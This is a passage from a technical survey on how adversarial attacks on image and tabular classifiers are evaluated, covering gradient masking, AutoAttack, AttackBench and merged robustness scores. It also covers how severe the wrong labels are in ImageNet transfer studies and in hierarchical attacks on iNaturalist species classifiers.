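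An attack can also optimize the wrong loss. In early experiments, Khan and colleagues accidentally included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that their attack tried to raise. The penalty interfered with the attack, so the models looked much more robust than they were. The researchers corrected the mistake and warn others about it.

Gradient masking is harder to spot. A defence masks its gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Multiplying all of a model's logits by 1,000 can be enough to do this. The order of the labels stays the same for every image, so the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. But for the pedestrian image from earlier, with original logits of 4.0 for "pedestrian", 3.5 for "cyclist" and −1.0 for "empty road", the probability of "cyclist" falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.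 The probability of "pedestrian" becomes exactly 1, and every entry in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to move in.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly all of its gradient entries were zero, and PGD with cross-entropy had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the model's decisions, made the same attack far more effective.

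Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated, had masked its gradients in the same way a few years earlier. Its developers had claimed that it cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%, according to Khan and colleagues. Croce and Hein write that stronger or better-adapted attacks later broke most proposed defences. They cite, among other works, a 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where "obfuscated" means masked.

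### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein concluded that developers needed a test they could not tune, even by accident. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds.

Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled, and then continues from the best point it has found. One version raises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its untargeted form is

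DLR = −(Z(y) − largest other Z) / (largest Z − third-largest Z)

For the pedestrian image, this loss is −(4.0 − 3.5) / (4.0 + 1.0) = −0.1. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays at −0.1 and the developer can't mask it by rescaling. Carlini and Wagner's plain logit margin lacks this protection, although rescaling weakens it less than it weakens cross-entropy.

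Of the other two attacks, FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between two labels. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, so masked gradients can't stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the exception, it was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of PGD. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly by five CIFAR-10 models, from Mądry, Wang, Atzmon, Pang, Xiao and their respective co-authors. The attack budget was 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

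| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Wang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Atzmon | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

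The Wang defence was reported to be almost 20 points more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, but it was 17 points less robust under AutoAttack. The Pang defence classified 89.48% of images correctly under an attack using cross-entropy loss and none under two other attacks, so an evaluation with cross-entropy alone would have made it look almost invulnerable. Against the Xiao defence, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack, which uses random search, did better than any of the gradient methods.

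In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. With their best standard PGD setting, average robust accuracy was 54.84% using cross-entropy and 50.47% using DLR. With Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically, it was 54.00% and 48.53%, respectively. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while switching from standard PGD to Auto-PGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9.

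Targeting specific labels also helped. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Auto-PGD with DLR found more errors in 35 of 36 cases when it targeted nine wrong labels in turn than when it accepted any wrong label. AutoAttack therefore uses the targeted forms of DLR and FAB, with the nine wrong labels that score highest on the unaltered image. This covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image, and AutoAttack never targets the 990 with the lowest scores, even if one of them would be the most harmful error.

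Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. It has since become a common standard, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings and the variety of its attacks. But fixed settings can't suit every defence, so the RobustBench leaderboard lists two figures for each model: the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best-known accuracy, which is the lowest that any evaluation has established (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). For the second-placed CIFAR-10 model mentioned earlier, an adapted attack lowered the accuracy to two points below the AutoAttack result.

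RobustBench covered more than 120 defences in 2022, and Bunzel drew on 186 for a survey in 2026. Scores have also risen, from 59.53% accuracy at the 8/255 budget for the strongest CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's main results to 73.71% for the leader in April 2026. The budget and the test images stayed the same, so most of that difference probably reflects better defences.

### Attacks with the same name

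AttackBench, the framework by Cinà and colleagues, tests attacks, whereas AutoAttack tests defences. Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, but each paper uses its own models, settings and amount of computation. Giving every attack the same number of steps doesn't make the comparison fair, because some attacks need several passes through the network per step. AttackBench therefore allows each attack 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, and records the smallest successful perturbation the attack finds at any point in its run. It runs fixed-budget attacks such as PGD repeatedly with different perturbation budgets to find the smallest perturbation for them too.

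Cinà and colleagues then combine the best result for each image from all the attacks they tested. This combined attack stands in for the true smallest distances, which nobody knows. An attack's score on a model is

optimality = (box − area under the attack's curve) / (box − area under the combined curve)

where the box is the area the curve would enclose if accuracy never fell from its starting value, up to the budget at which the combined attack brings it to zero. For example, if the box has an area of 0.9, the combined curve 0.4 and the attack's own curve 0.5, the score is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. An attack that always matches the combined result scores 100%. The final ranking uses the average over several models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

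Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Under the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, the two forms of Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. FGSM and the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner both scored about 63%, though Carlini-Wagner took almost 300 times as long as FGSM. Carlini-Wagner was at a disadvantage, however, because most implementations run 10,000 steps for each value of the constant c, and Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search into 2,000 passes. Its score might well be higher with more passes.

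Scores sometimes varied more between versions of the same attack than between different attacks. On ImageNet with the L-infinity norm, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% and the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used DLR loss. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the original scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART started each search from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. Cinà and colleagues also found bugs that made some attacks crash. If a paper says only that it used "Auto-PGD", readers therefore can't tell how hard it tested a defence.

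Like AutoAttack, AttackBench does not account for the severity of errors. It runs attacks only in their untargeted form, except for methods, such as targeted Auto-PGD, that try several labels and keep the best result. An attack gets the same credit whichever wrong label it reaches.

### What a merged score hides

Some researchers combine several measures into one number. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, do this in AURORA, a tool for models that classify rows in a table. Attacks designed for images can produce rows that make no sense, such as a network connection that uses several protocols at once. AURORA therefore gives less weight to altered rows that break the table's rules or lie too far from the originals. Its score runs from 0 to 100:

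score = 100 − (targeted success + changed labels + accuracy loss) / 3

The first two terms are percentages that AURORA reduces to account for implausible rows. The third is the relative drop in accuracy, which AURORA does not adjust this way.

Silva and colleagues applied AURORA to a model that sorts network connections into harmless traffic and three kinds of intrusion. They ran one group of attacks that respected the table's rules and another group in its original form. They then either averaged over all the attacks in a group or took the most effective one for each part of the score. The same model received four very different results:

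| Attacks | Average | Most effective |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to tabular data | 65 | 13 |
| In their original form | 83 | 73 |

On AURORA's scale, these results range from "not robust" to "very robust". The score of 13 is the most informative. One attack, A2PM, changed 89.2% of the labels, and its targeted form made the model accept 84.53% of the intrusions as harmless traffic. The score of 65 is much higher mainly because it averages A2PM with weaker attacks, including one that never changed a label. According to the published figures, leaving out that ineffective attack would lower the average from 65 to the mid-fifties. A tester who averages scores can therefore make a model look more robust by adding an attack that doesn't work.

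The scores of 83 and 73 have a different flaw. One of the unadapted attacks changed 81.8% of the labels, but it did so with impossible rows, where fields that should contain 0 or 1 held values as high as 247,739. AURORA cut that rate to 0.12%. But the accuracy loss from the same rows still counts in full, and it accounts for nearly all of the 27 points between 73 and a perfect score. Silva and colleagues warn against judging the model by these two scores because they come from unsuitable attacks.

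The merged score also hides which errors the attacks caused. AURORA includes a separate table comparing the model's labels before and after an attack. For one of the weaker attacks, the labels of 94 out of 1,000 connections changed: 59 from an intrusion to harmless traffic, 14 from harmless traffic to an intrusion, and 21 from one kind of intrusion to another. The "changed labels" term counts all 94 equally, though a network operator would probably care most about the 59. The "targeted success" term does measure intrusions that pass as harmless, but it makes up only a third of the merged score, and its value can't be recovered from the total.

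*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) rates medical models with a Security Posture Score, which merges even more. The score is a weighted sum that combines resistance to FGSM and to a black-box attack with two properties unrelated to evasion: how hard it is to tell whose records the model was trained on, and how accurate its stated probabilities are. Good privacy can therefore make up for poor resistance to attack. Eniolade takes the weights from his own earlier paper and acknowledges that nobody has independently validated them.

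### The case for plain robust accuracy

Robust accuracy has advantages over such scores. Two research groups that use the same test images, norm, budget and attack can compare their results directly, and RobustBench applies one set of rules to hundreds of models. Nobody has to decide how much worse it is to miss a pedestrian than to mistake one for a cyclist. A cost matrix gives the developer of a defence one more setting to choose, and AURORA's results of 13 and 83 for one model show how much such choices can matter.

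Robust accuracy can also be used without knowing what the attacker wants. If a model really resists every perturbation for 74% of images, no attacker can cause errors on more than 26%, whatever their aim. This also limits the harm, since the mean cost per image can't exceed the error rate multiplied by the highest cost in the matrix.

That limit is often too loose to be useful. With an error rate of 40% and a highest cost of 20, the limit for models A and B in the earlier example is 8.0 per image, but their mean costs were 1.16 and 6.10.

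Robust accuracy also involves a judgement about harm, because it treats all errors as equally harmful. It ranks models the same way as a cost matrix with 0 for every correct label and 1 for every wrong one, since the mean cost under that matrix is the error rate. That is a reasonable choice for a leaderboard, which serves people with many different uses in mind. It is hard to defend for a car or a hospital, where some errors clearly do more harm than others, even if nobody can say exactly how much.

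Researchers could keep most of the advantages of robust accuracy by also publishing a table of true labels against the labels the model gave under attack. Readers could compute robust accuracy from the table and apply any cost matrix they liked. The resulting cost would still understate the danger from an attacker who shares their view of which errors are worst, because the attack used to produce the table was designed to cause errors of any kind.

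## Where adversarial examples land: the ImageNet study of wrong labels

Papers on attacks rarely report which wrong labels their adversarial examples receive. Ozbulak and colleagues reported them for 289,244 adversarial examples made from ImageNet photographs. They found that most of the wrong labels were close to the right one, such as one dog breed for another, and asked whether such errors should count as successful attacks.

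### Aiming at one label, counting any

The study used five convolutional image classifiers (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Large), which were a new design at the time. The researchers attacked only the 19,025 images, out of 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, that all seven models classified correctly.

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) generated the adversarial examples for a companion paper, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. They drew a wrong label at random for each image and ran a targeted attack towards it on one of the models. They used PGD with 50 steps and a budget of 38/255, and Carlini-Wagner with κ = 20. If an attack failed, they drew another label, up to five times. After every step they tested the altered image on the other six models and kept the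 smallest change that made another model misclassify it.

The attacks were targeted, but the researchers counted untargeted transfer, in which any wrong label from the second model is a success. For example, if an attack on ResNet-50 pushes a photograph of a beagle towards "teapot" and AlexNet labels the altered photograph "basset hound", the attack has succeeded against AlexNet. Papers on transfer usually count this way because the target label seldom carries over from one ImageNet model to another.

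Seven models form 42 ordered pairs, so each attack could transfer 42 times per image. PGD transferred in about 22% of these cases and Carlini-Wagner in about 14%.

Two features of this design affect which labels appear. For a photograph of a dog, the random target lay outside the dog family about 87% of the time, so the attack did not favour other dogs. If the second model still predicted another breed, that reflects which classes that model confuses more than the attacker's choice of target. But keeping the smallest successful change favours labels just across the nearest decision boundary. With larger changes, the model might have labelled some of the basset hounds as something less like a beagle.

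### Close to the model's own second choice

Of the 289,244 adversarial examples, 71.1% received a label that the fooled model had already ranked among its top five for the unaltered image. One of those five is the correct label, so only four wrong ones are available, and a wrong label drawn at random would be among them 0.4% of the time. For the top three, which contain two wrong labels, the share was 59.6%. (The paper's text gives the top-five count as 215,717, which would be 74.6%. This looks like a misprint for 205,717, which gives 71.1% and also fits the separate percentages for the two attacks.)

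The companion paper helps explain why the share is so high. Ozbulak and colleagues found that an attack transfers most easily when the second-ranked label is nearly as probable as the first. For PGD examples made on ViT-Large and tested on AlexNet, they sorted the images by the ratio between these two probabilities. In the 10% of images where the probabilities were closest, 88.2% of the attacks transferred, compared with 1.7% in the 10% where they were furthest apart. The successful examples therefore come disproportionately from images for which a model already gave its top two labels similar probabilities.

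A highly ranked label is not necessarily similar to the right one, however. Many ImageNet photographs show several things but carry only one label, so the runner-up may be another object in the picture. Ozbulak and colleagues measured similarity using WordNet, the dictionary of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its tree of classes. They counted how often the wrong label stayed in the same group as the right one, for example among the 130 classes of canines.

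### Correcting for the size of the group

Canine images stayed canine in 84.6% of cases, bird images stayed birds in 71.4% and feline images stayed feline in 51.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because more wrong labels fall within a large group by chance. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge this but do not correct for it. A simple correction is to compare each figure with the rate expected if every wrong label were equally likely. A canine image has 999 possible wrong labels, of which 129 are canine, so 12.9% of errors would stay canine by chance.

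| Group | Classes | Stayed in group | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% | 2.2 |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 6.6 |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12 |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 43 |
| Artifacts | 522 | 89.3% | 52.2% | 1.7 |
| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 2.7 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 14 |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 |

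The correction reverses the order of the three animal groups. Felines have the lowest raw share but exceed chance by the largest factor. The ratio is also biased, because it can't exceed 7.7 for canines even if every error stays in the group, while for felines it could reach 83. The safest comparison is between groups of similar size. Canines and devices have almost the same number of classes, yet errors on canines stayed in the group two and a half times as often as errors on devices.

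The 90.0% for organisms partly reflects chance, because two in five randomly chosen wrong labels would also be organisms. Chance explains even more of the near-identical figure for artifacts (man-made objects). Among artifacts, errors on wheeled vehicles usually produced another wheeled vehicle, whereas errors on mechanisms left the group almost as often as random labels would. WordNet groups words by meaning, and mechanisms probably share a function more than an appearance, so a wrong label from outside the group may still name something that looks similar.

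The pooled figures also mix very different models. SqueezeNet accounts for 28% of the successful examples made from organism images, and ViT-Large for 6%. For these images, 86.8% of AlexNet's errors fell within the five classes it had ranked highest before the attack, compared with 55.6% for ViT-Base. The share of errors on canine images that went to another canine class was similar for the two models, at 81.7% for AlexNet and 85.7% for ViT-Base. So ViT-Base often chose a dog breed that it had not ranked highly before the attack.

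No one appears to have repeated the study on newer models, so the results for these two transformers are the best available hint of how its findings would carry over to such models.

### The same confusions without an attacker

Models also confuse similar classes when nobody attacks them. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022) sorted 253 ImageNet classes into ten groups, such as birds, dogs and trucks. A network trained to name only the group was right 96.52% of the time, while one of the same design trained to name the exact class was right 71.18% of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that most errors are between classes in the same group.

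If the second network had left the correct group as rarely as the first, about 88% of its errors would have stayed within that group. Chance alone would keep about 27% there, mainly because 116 of the 253 classes are dogs. The first calculation gives 94% for dogs, 81% for birds and 63% for cats, each somewhat higher than the share Ozbulak and colleagues measured under attack. But it combines two separately trained networks, and a model with 253 classes has fewer labels outside the group than one with 1,000, so the gap is too uncertain to show that attacks push errors further from the correct label.

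In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) examined individual errors made by 962 models. They built 161 small groups of classes that an untrained person might reasonably confuse, and set aside predictions that a more complete set of labels would count as correct. Confusions within these groups made up as much as 88% of the remaining errors on organisms and 50% of those on artifacts. An average organism group has about ten classes, so random errors would stay within the group about 1% of the time. Errors under adversarial attack show a similar contrast between organisms and artifacts.

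On ordinary images, a smaller share of the more accurate models' errors was also severe, which Peychev and colleagues define as not covered by any of their milder explanations. The seven-model study found no such improvement under transfer attacks. When AlexNet misclassified an attacked image of an organism, the wrong label was still an organism 92.2% of the time, compared with 84.8% for ViT-Base and 85.8% for ViT-Large. The transformers were harder to fool than AlexNet, so the examples that did fool them may have needed larger changes. Still, a developer can't assume that a more accurate model that makes milder errors on ordinary images will also do so under attack.

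### Which classes give way

The seven-model study covers only transfer attacks on undefended models. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reports results for defended models under direct attack. They used adversarial training on six datasets and measured robust accuracy separately for each class.

Robust accuracy differed widely between classes. On CIFAR-10, a network with standard adversarial training had an overall robust accuracy of 52.1% under PGD, with 71.6% for automobiles and 25.3% for cats. The four vehicle classes averaged 66% and the six animal classes 43%. On ImageNet, the gap between classes reached 80 percentage points. Cats were the weakest CIFAR-10 class and automobiles the strongest in every combination of four defences and five attacks, which suggests that the dataset causes much of the imbalance.

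Stronger attacks made the imbalance worse. Replacing FGSM with PGD lowered the same network's accuracy by 16 points on cats and by 10 on automobiles. Tian and colleagues designed a variant called Temperature-PGD to exploit this imbalance. It multiplies the logits by a constant before computing the loss, which concentrates the gradient on the leading labels. This helps against defended models whose probabilities are so evenly spread that ordinary PGD has no clear direction to follow.

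They also published the labels that a defended network gave to 1,000 cat images, before and after this attack. This allows a direct comparison between ordinary and adversarial errors on the same network and images:

| Label given to a cat | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 710 | 262 |
| Another animal | 248 | 641 |
| A vehicle | 42 | 97 |
| Share of errors that stay within animals | 85.5% | 86.9% |

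If wrong labels were chosen at random, 56% of the errors would stay within animals, since five of the nine wrong labels are animals. In this case, the attack multiplied the number of errors by two and a half but hardly changed the shares that went to animals and vehicles. The number of cats labelled as vehicles still more than doubled, from 42 to 97, which matters to anyone concerned with how many distant errors the network makes.

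The most common wrong label for the attacked cats was "dog", with 254 images. In a related experiment, Tian and colleagues removed dogs from the training data and retrained the network. Of 200 cat images that the original network had labeled "dog" under attack, the retrained network labeled 119 correctly under attack.

The same pairing lets a developer trade one class's robustness for another's. Tian and colleagues gave the robustness of dogs less weight in training. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. This is a small loss in robust accuracy over the two classes, but it might be a gain under a cost matrix if errors on cats did more harm.

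### Is a near miss a successful attack?

The complaint about trivial errors goes back at least to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which described mistaking one breed of sled dog for another as uninteresting. It proposed an attack that targets the label the model considers least likely, which is usually very different from the true one. Ozbulak and colleagues also call many confusions between similar classes plausible misclassifications, and ask whether confusing two brown dogs should count as much as misreading a road sign and causing a crash.

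The two attacks had 210,168 chances to transfer on canine images, and 25.4% succeeded. The success rate falls to 3.9% if only labels outside the canine group count. Canines mistaken for other canines make up about 16% of all the successes in the study, so a single transfer rate for ImageNet partly measures how often an attack makes a model confuse one dog breed with another.

One reason to discount near misses is that the original label may be wrong. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not show the labelled animal. In the European goldfinch class, 90% of the images were mislabelled, and most of those showed the American species. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports frequent mix-ups between weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets. A model that changes its answer from "mink" to "polecat" under attack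 may have switched to the correct label. Ozbulak and colleagues used only images on which seven models agreed with the label, which probably removed many such cases. It can't have removed all of them, because the training images contain the same mix-ups and several models can learn the same wrong label.

Another reason is the size of the perturbations. They were capped at 38/255, more than nine times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. Many were smaller, but the PGD examples that transferred from ViT-Large to AlexNet still averaged about 20/255, five times the usual budget. In the companion paper, Ozbulak and colleagues found that random noise and uniform changes in brightness under the same cap made at least one model err on 9,615 of the 19,025 images. If noise can make a model label a beagle as a basset hound, we learn little about the attack when PGD causes the same error.

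But there is a strong case for counting near misses as errors when assessing a model's reliability. Every model in the study labelled every unaltered photograph correctly, so a near miss on a dog means that the model failed after a change that left the dog recognizable. An application that sorts dogs by breed fails at its only task when it confuses two breeds. A near miss can also be dangerous. ImageNet's 17 snake classes include the harmless garter snake and the venomous Indian cobra. In the study, 53.1% of errors on snakes produced another snake, and all of these count as near misses in the class tree, including any cobra labelled a garter snake.

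Human judgement has a similar limit. The reviewers in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) graded ImageNet mistakes by severity and called a mistake major if a person who understands the classes would find it obviously wrong. Labelling a dog as an airplane is a major mistake by this standard, but mislabelling the cobra might not be, because a person can find two snakes hard to tell apart even when one is dangerous.

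How much a near miss matters depends on what the attack is meant to show. A near miss is a real failure of the classifier, and robust accuracy rightly includes it, but it is weak evidence that an attacker can cause harm unless someone has shown that the particular confusion is harmful. An author who reports transfer on ImageNet could give the rates for any wrong label and for labels outside the group, along with the rates for random noise of the same size. Jeanneret and colleagues' Average Mistake would also measure how far the wrong labels are from the right ones.

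An attacker might also exceed the 3.9% for canines. None of the attacks looked for the easiest way to move the second model's prediction out of the canine group. Attacks designed to force a coarse error do look for the easiest way out of a group.

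## Attacks that use a tree of species: the iNaturalist study

Jeanneret and colleagues designed three attacks that choose among wrong labels by their distance from the true label. Each attack is PGD with a different loss. They ran the attacks against defended models that identify species from photographs. The photographs, the tree of species and the Average Mistake come from Bertinetto and colleagues.

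### Seven possible distances

The dataset, iNaturalist-H, covers 1,010 species. Its tree has eight levels: species, genus, family, order, class, phylum, kingdom and a single root. Two species in the same genus are at distance 1, and two species that share only the root are at distance 7. The table shows the number of groups at each level and how often a wrong species drawn at random would be at each distance. The last column is calculated from the mean and spread of the group sizes that Jeanneret and colleagues published.

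| Distance | Smallest shared group | Groups at that level | Share of random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genus | 72 | 1.5% |
| 2 | Family | 57 | 0.7% |
| 3 | Order | 34 | 1.7% |
| 4 | Class | 9 | 33% |
| 5 | Phylum | 4 | 14% |
| 6 | Kingdom | 3 | 5% |
| 7 | Root only | 1 | 45% |

Random errors would have an average distance of about 5.5, but the steps between distances are uneven. With 72 genera in 57 families, at least 42 families contain only one genus, so species in those families have no wrong label at distance 2. Bertinetto and colleagues advise reading the distance as a logarithm, because the number of species in a group tends to grow exponentially with the group's height in the tree, so an error at distance 4 isn't simply twice as bad as one at distance 2.

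### Three changes to the loss

PGD normally raises the cross-entropy loss, which compares the true label with every wrong label. The three attacks change which labels are compared. In the formulas below, z(k) is the logit of species k, y is the true species and d(y, k) is the distance between y and k. The attacker chooses a height h from 1 to 6.

The Lower Hierarchical Attack (LHA) compares the true species only with near ones:

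LHA@h = −log [ exp z(y) / sum of exp z(k) over all k with d(y, k) ≤ h ]

The sum includes the true species itself, which is at distance 0. The Greater Hierarchical Attack (GHA) compares the true species only with distant ones:

GHA@h = −log [ exp z(y) / ( exp z(y) + sum of exp z(k) over all k with d(y, k) ≥ h ) ]

Every wrong species is at least at distance 1, so GHA@1 is ordinary PGD.

The Node-based Hierarchical Attack (NHA) compares whole groups. It gives each group at height h the largest logit of any species in it, M(group), and attacks the group that contains the true species:

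NHA@h = −log [ exp M(true group) / sum of exp M(g) over all groups g at height h ]

The exact probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its species. Jeanneret and colleagues use the largest logit instead because it is quicker to compute and usually close to the exact value.

A small invented tree of species shows the difference. The photograph is of a mallard. The mallard and the teal are ducks, the bullfrog and the tree frog are frogs, and all four are animals. The oak is a plant. The last four columns give the rate at which each loss rises with that species' logit, so the attacker tries to raise the logits with positive entries and lower those with negative ones.

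| Species | Distance | Logit | PGD | LHA@1 | GHA@2 | NHA@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard | 0 | 4.0 | −0.44 | −0.27 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Teal | 1 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Bullfrog | 2 | 2.5 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Tree frog | 2 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Oak | 3 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For example, exp 4.0 is 54.6 and exp 3.0 is 20.1, so the LHA@1 loss is −log(54.6 / 74.7), or 0.31. The loss is 0.34 for GHA@2 and 0.24 for NHA@1. Among the wrong labels, PGD pushes up the teal's score the most. LHA@1 pushes up only the teal's score, while GHA@2 and NHA@1 push up the scores of the frogs and the oak.

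GHA@2 and NHA@1 look alike at this point, but can soon diverge. Suppose that after a few steps, the mallard's logit has fallen to 2.5, the teal's has risen to 3.2 and the bullfrog's to 3.0. The model now outputs "teal", an error at distance 1. The GHA@2 loss has no term for the teal, so the attack does nothing to lower the teal's logit and may end with that mild error. In NHA@1, the teal now has the largest logit among the ducks, so the next step lowers that logit and raises the bullfrog's. Once the bullfrog's logit exceeds the teal's, the error is at distance 2.

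This makes NHA better at reaching distant labels, but also more likely to fail. While it lowers the teal's logit, nothing in its loss keeps the mallard's logit low, so the mallard's logit can rise again. If the search ends before a frog has the highest logit, the model may still output the correct label.

### Which attack does what

Jeanneret and colleagues tested the attacks on a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, after adversarial training. They ran each attack for 50 steps of 1/255 and altered only the images that the model had classified correctly. (Doubling the steps to 100 lowered accuracy under PGD by just 0.01 points.)

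With a budget of 4/255, PGD cut accuracy on the validation images from 31.40% to 12.33%, while the Average Mistake went from 3.21 to 3.20. The attack caused many more errors, but on average they were about as distant in the tree of species as the model's ordinary ones.

The Average Mistake is a poor guide here, though, because it includes the 68.6% of images that the model got wrong before any attack. The attacks left these images unaltered, so their errors, which dominate the average, are the same under every attack. Subtracting them gives the mean distance of the new errors alone. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures, and the final one counts correctly labelled images as distance zero.

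| Attack | Accuracy | Average Mistake | Mean distance, new errors | Mean distance, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.40% | 3.21 | – | 2.20 |
| PGD | 12.33% | 3.20 | 3.2 | 2.81 |
| LHA@1 | 14.64% | 2.98 | 2.0 | 2.54 |
| LHA@5 | 12.23% | 3.15 | 2.9 | 2.76 |
| GHA@2 | 14.71% | 3.32 | 3.8 | 2.83 |
| GHA@6 | 18.42% | 3.33 | 4.0 | 2.72 |
| NHA@1 | 15.12% | 3.38 | 4.1 | 2.87 |
| NHA@3 | 16.39% | 3.41 | 4.3 | 2.85 |
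| NHA@5 | 22.54% | 3.39 | 4.8 | 2.63 |

PGD's new errors have a mean distance of 3.2, so the conclusion holds for them too. The choice of loss affects the new errors much more than it affects the Average Mistake. The mean distance of the new errors ranges from 2.0 under LHA@1 to 4.8 under NHA@5, while the Average Mistake varies only between 2.98 and 3.41. For a similar model, Jeanneret and colleagues also computed the mean over successful attacks alone, which they call the "flipped" Average Mistake, and found that it was 0.86 to 1.67 levels higher under NHA than under PGD.

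LHA@5 lowered accuracy the most, but it beat PGD by only 0.1 percentage points, or about 42 of the 42,140 validation images. Jeanneret and colleagues were surprised that an attack with fewer labels to choose from could beat PGD. They suggest that some of the gradients PGD follows are useless.

The attacks that aimed for more distant errors succeeded less often. PGD made the model misclassify 61% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 52% for NHA@1 and 28% for NHA@5. NHA@5 is meant to push images out of their phylum, which would put every new error at distance 6 or 7. The mean distance was 4.8, so many of the errors stayed within the phylum.

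Which attack is worst depends on the measure. The errors NHA@5 causes are the most distant, but there are so few of them that the mean distance over all images is lower than under PGD. The genus-level attack NHA@1 has the highest mean distance over all images, though it is only about 2% higher than PGD's.

Attacking only correctly classified images also understates what an attacker could do. An attacker who wants a duck to be classified as an oak would still attack the image if the model had already mistaken the duck for another species of duck. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore put the NHA@3 loss into AutoAttack and attacked every image that the model had placed in the right taxonomic order, even if the species was wrong. The Average Mistake rose to 4.32, compared with 3.41 for the PGD version of NHA@3, although accuracy was about the same at 16.65%. Most of the increase probably comes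 from the additional images, although AutoAttack also uses a different search procedure.

### Learning kingdoms before species

Jeanneret and colleagues also proposed a defence, Curriculum for Hierarchical Adversarial Training (CHAT). The network first learns to identify the kingdom of the organism in each photograph, then the phylum, and so on down to the species. Each stage uses a variant of adversarial training that saves computation by obtaining the next perturbation and the next parameter update from the same backward pass.

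When training moves down a level, the network needs more outputs, so CHAT copies each group's weights to all of its subgroups. At the start of the last stage, all species in a genus therefore have identical logits, but the network can already separate them from other genera. The first three stages take 6% of the 200,000 training steps, and the species stage takes the last 65%. In a comparison at a budget of 4/255, making the stages equal in length lowered accuracy under PGD from 12.15% to 10.52%, below the 11.07% for training without a curriculum.

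The table compares the best models with and without CHAT, again on the validation images and with the new errors calculated separately.

| Budget | CHAT | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD | Average Mistake, no attack | Average Mistake, PGD | Mean distance, new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | No | 31.40% | 12.33% | 3.21 | 3.20 | 3.2 |
| 4/255 | Yes | 32.84% | 13.36% | 3.04 | 3.06 | 3.1 |
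| 6/255 | No | 24.87% | 7.13% | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.4 |
| 6/255 | Yes | 27.19% | 8.32% | 3.28 | 3.29 | 3.3 |
| 8/255 | No | 19.65% | 4.31% | 3.76 | 3.71 | 3.4 |
| 8/255 | Yes | 23.29% | 6.07% | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.5 |

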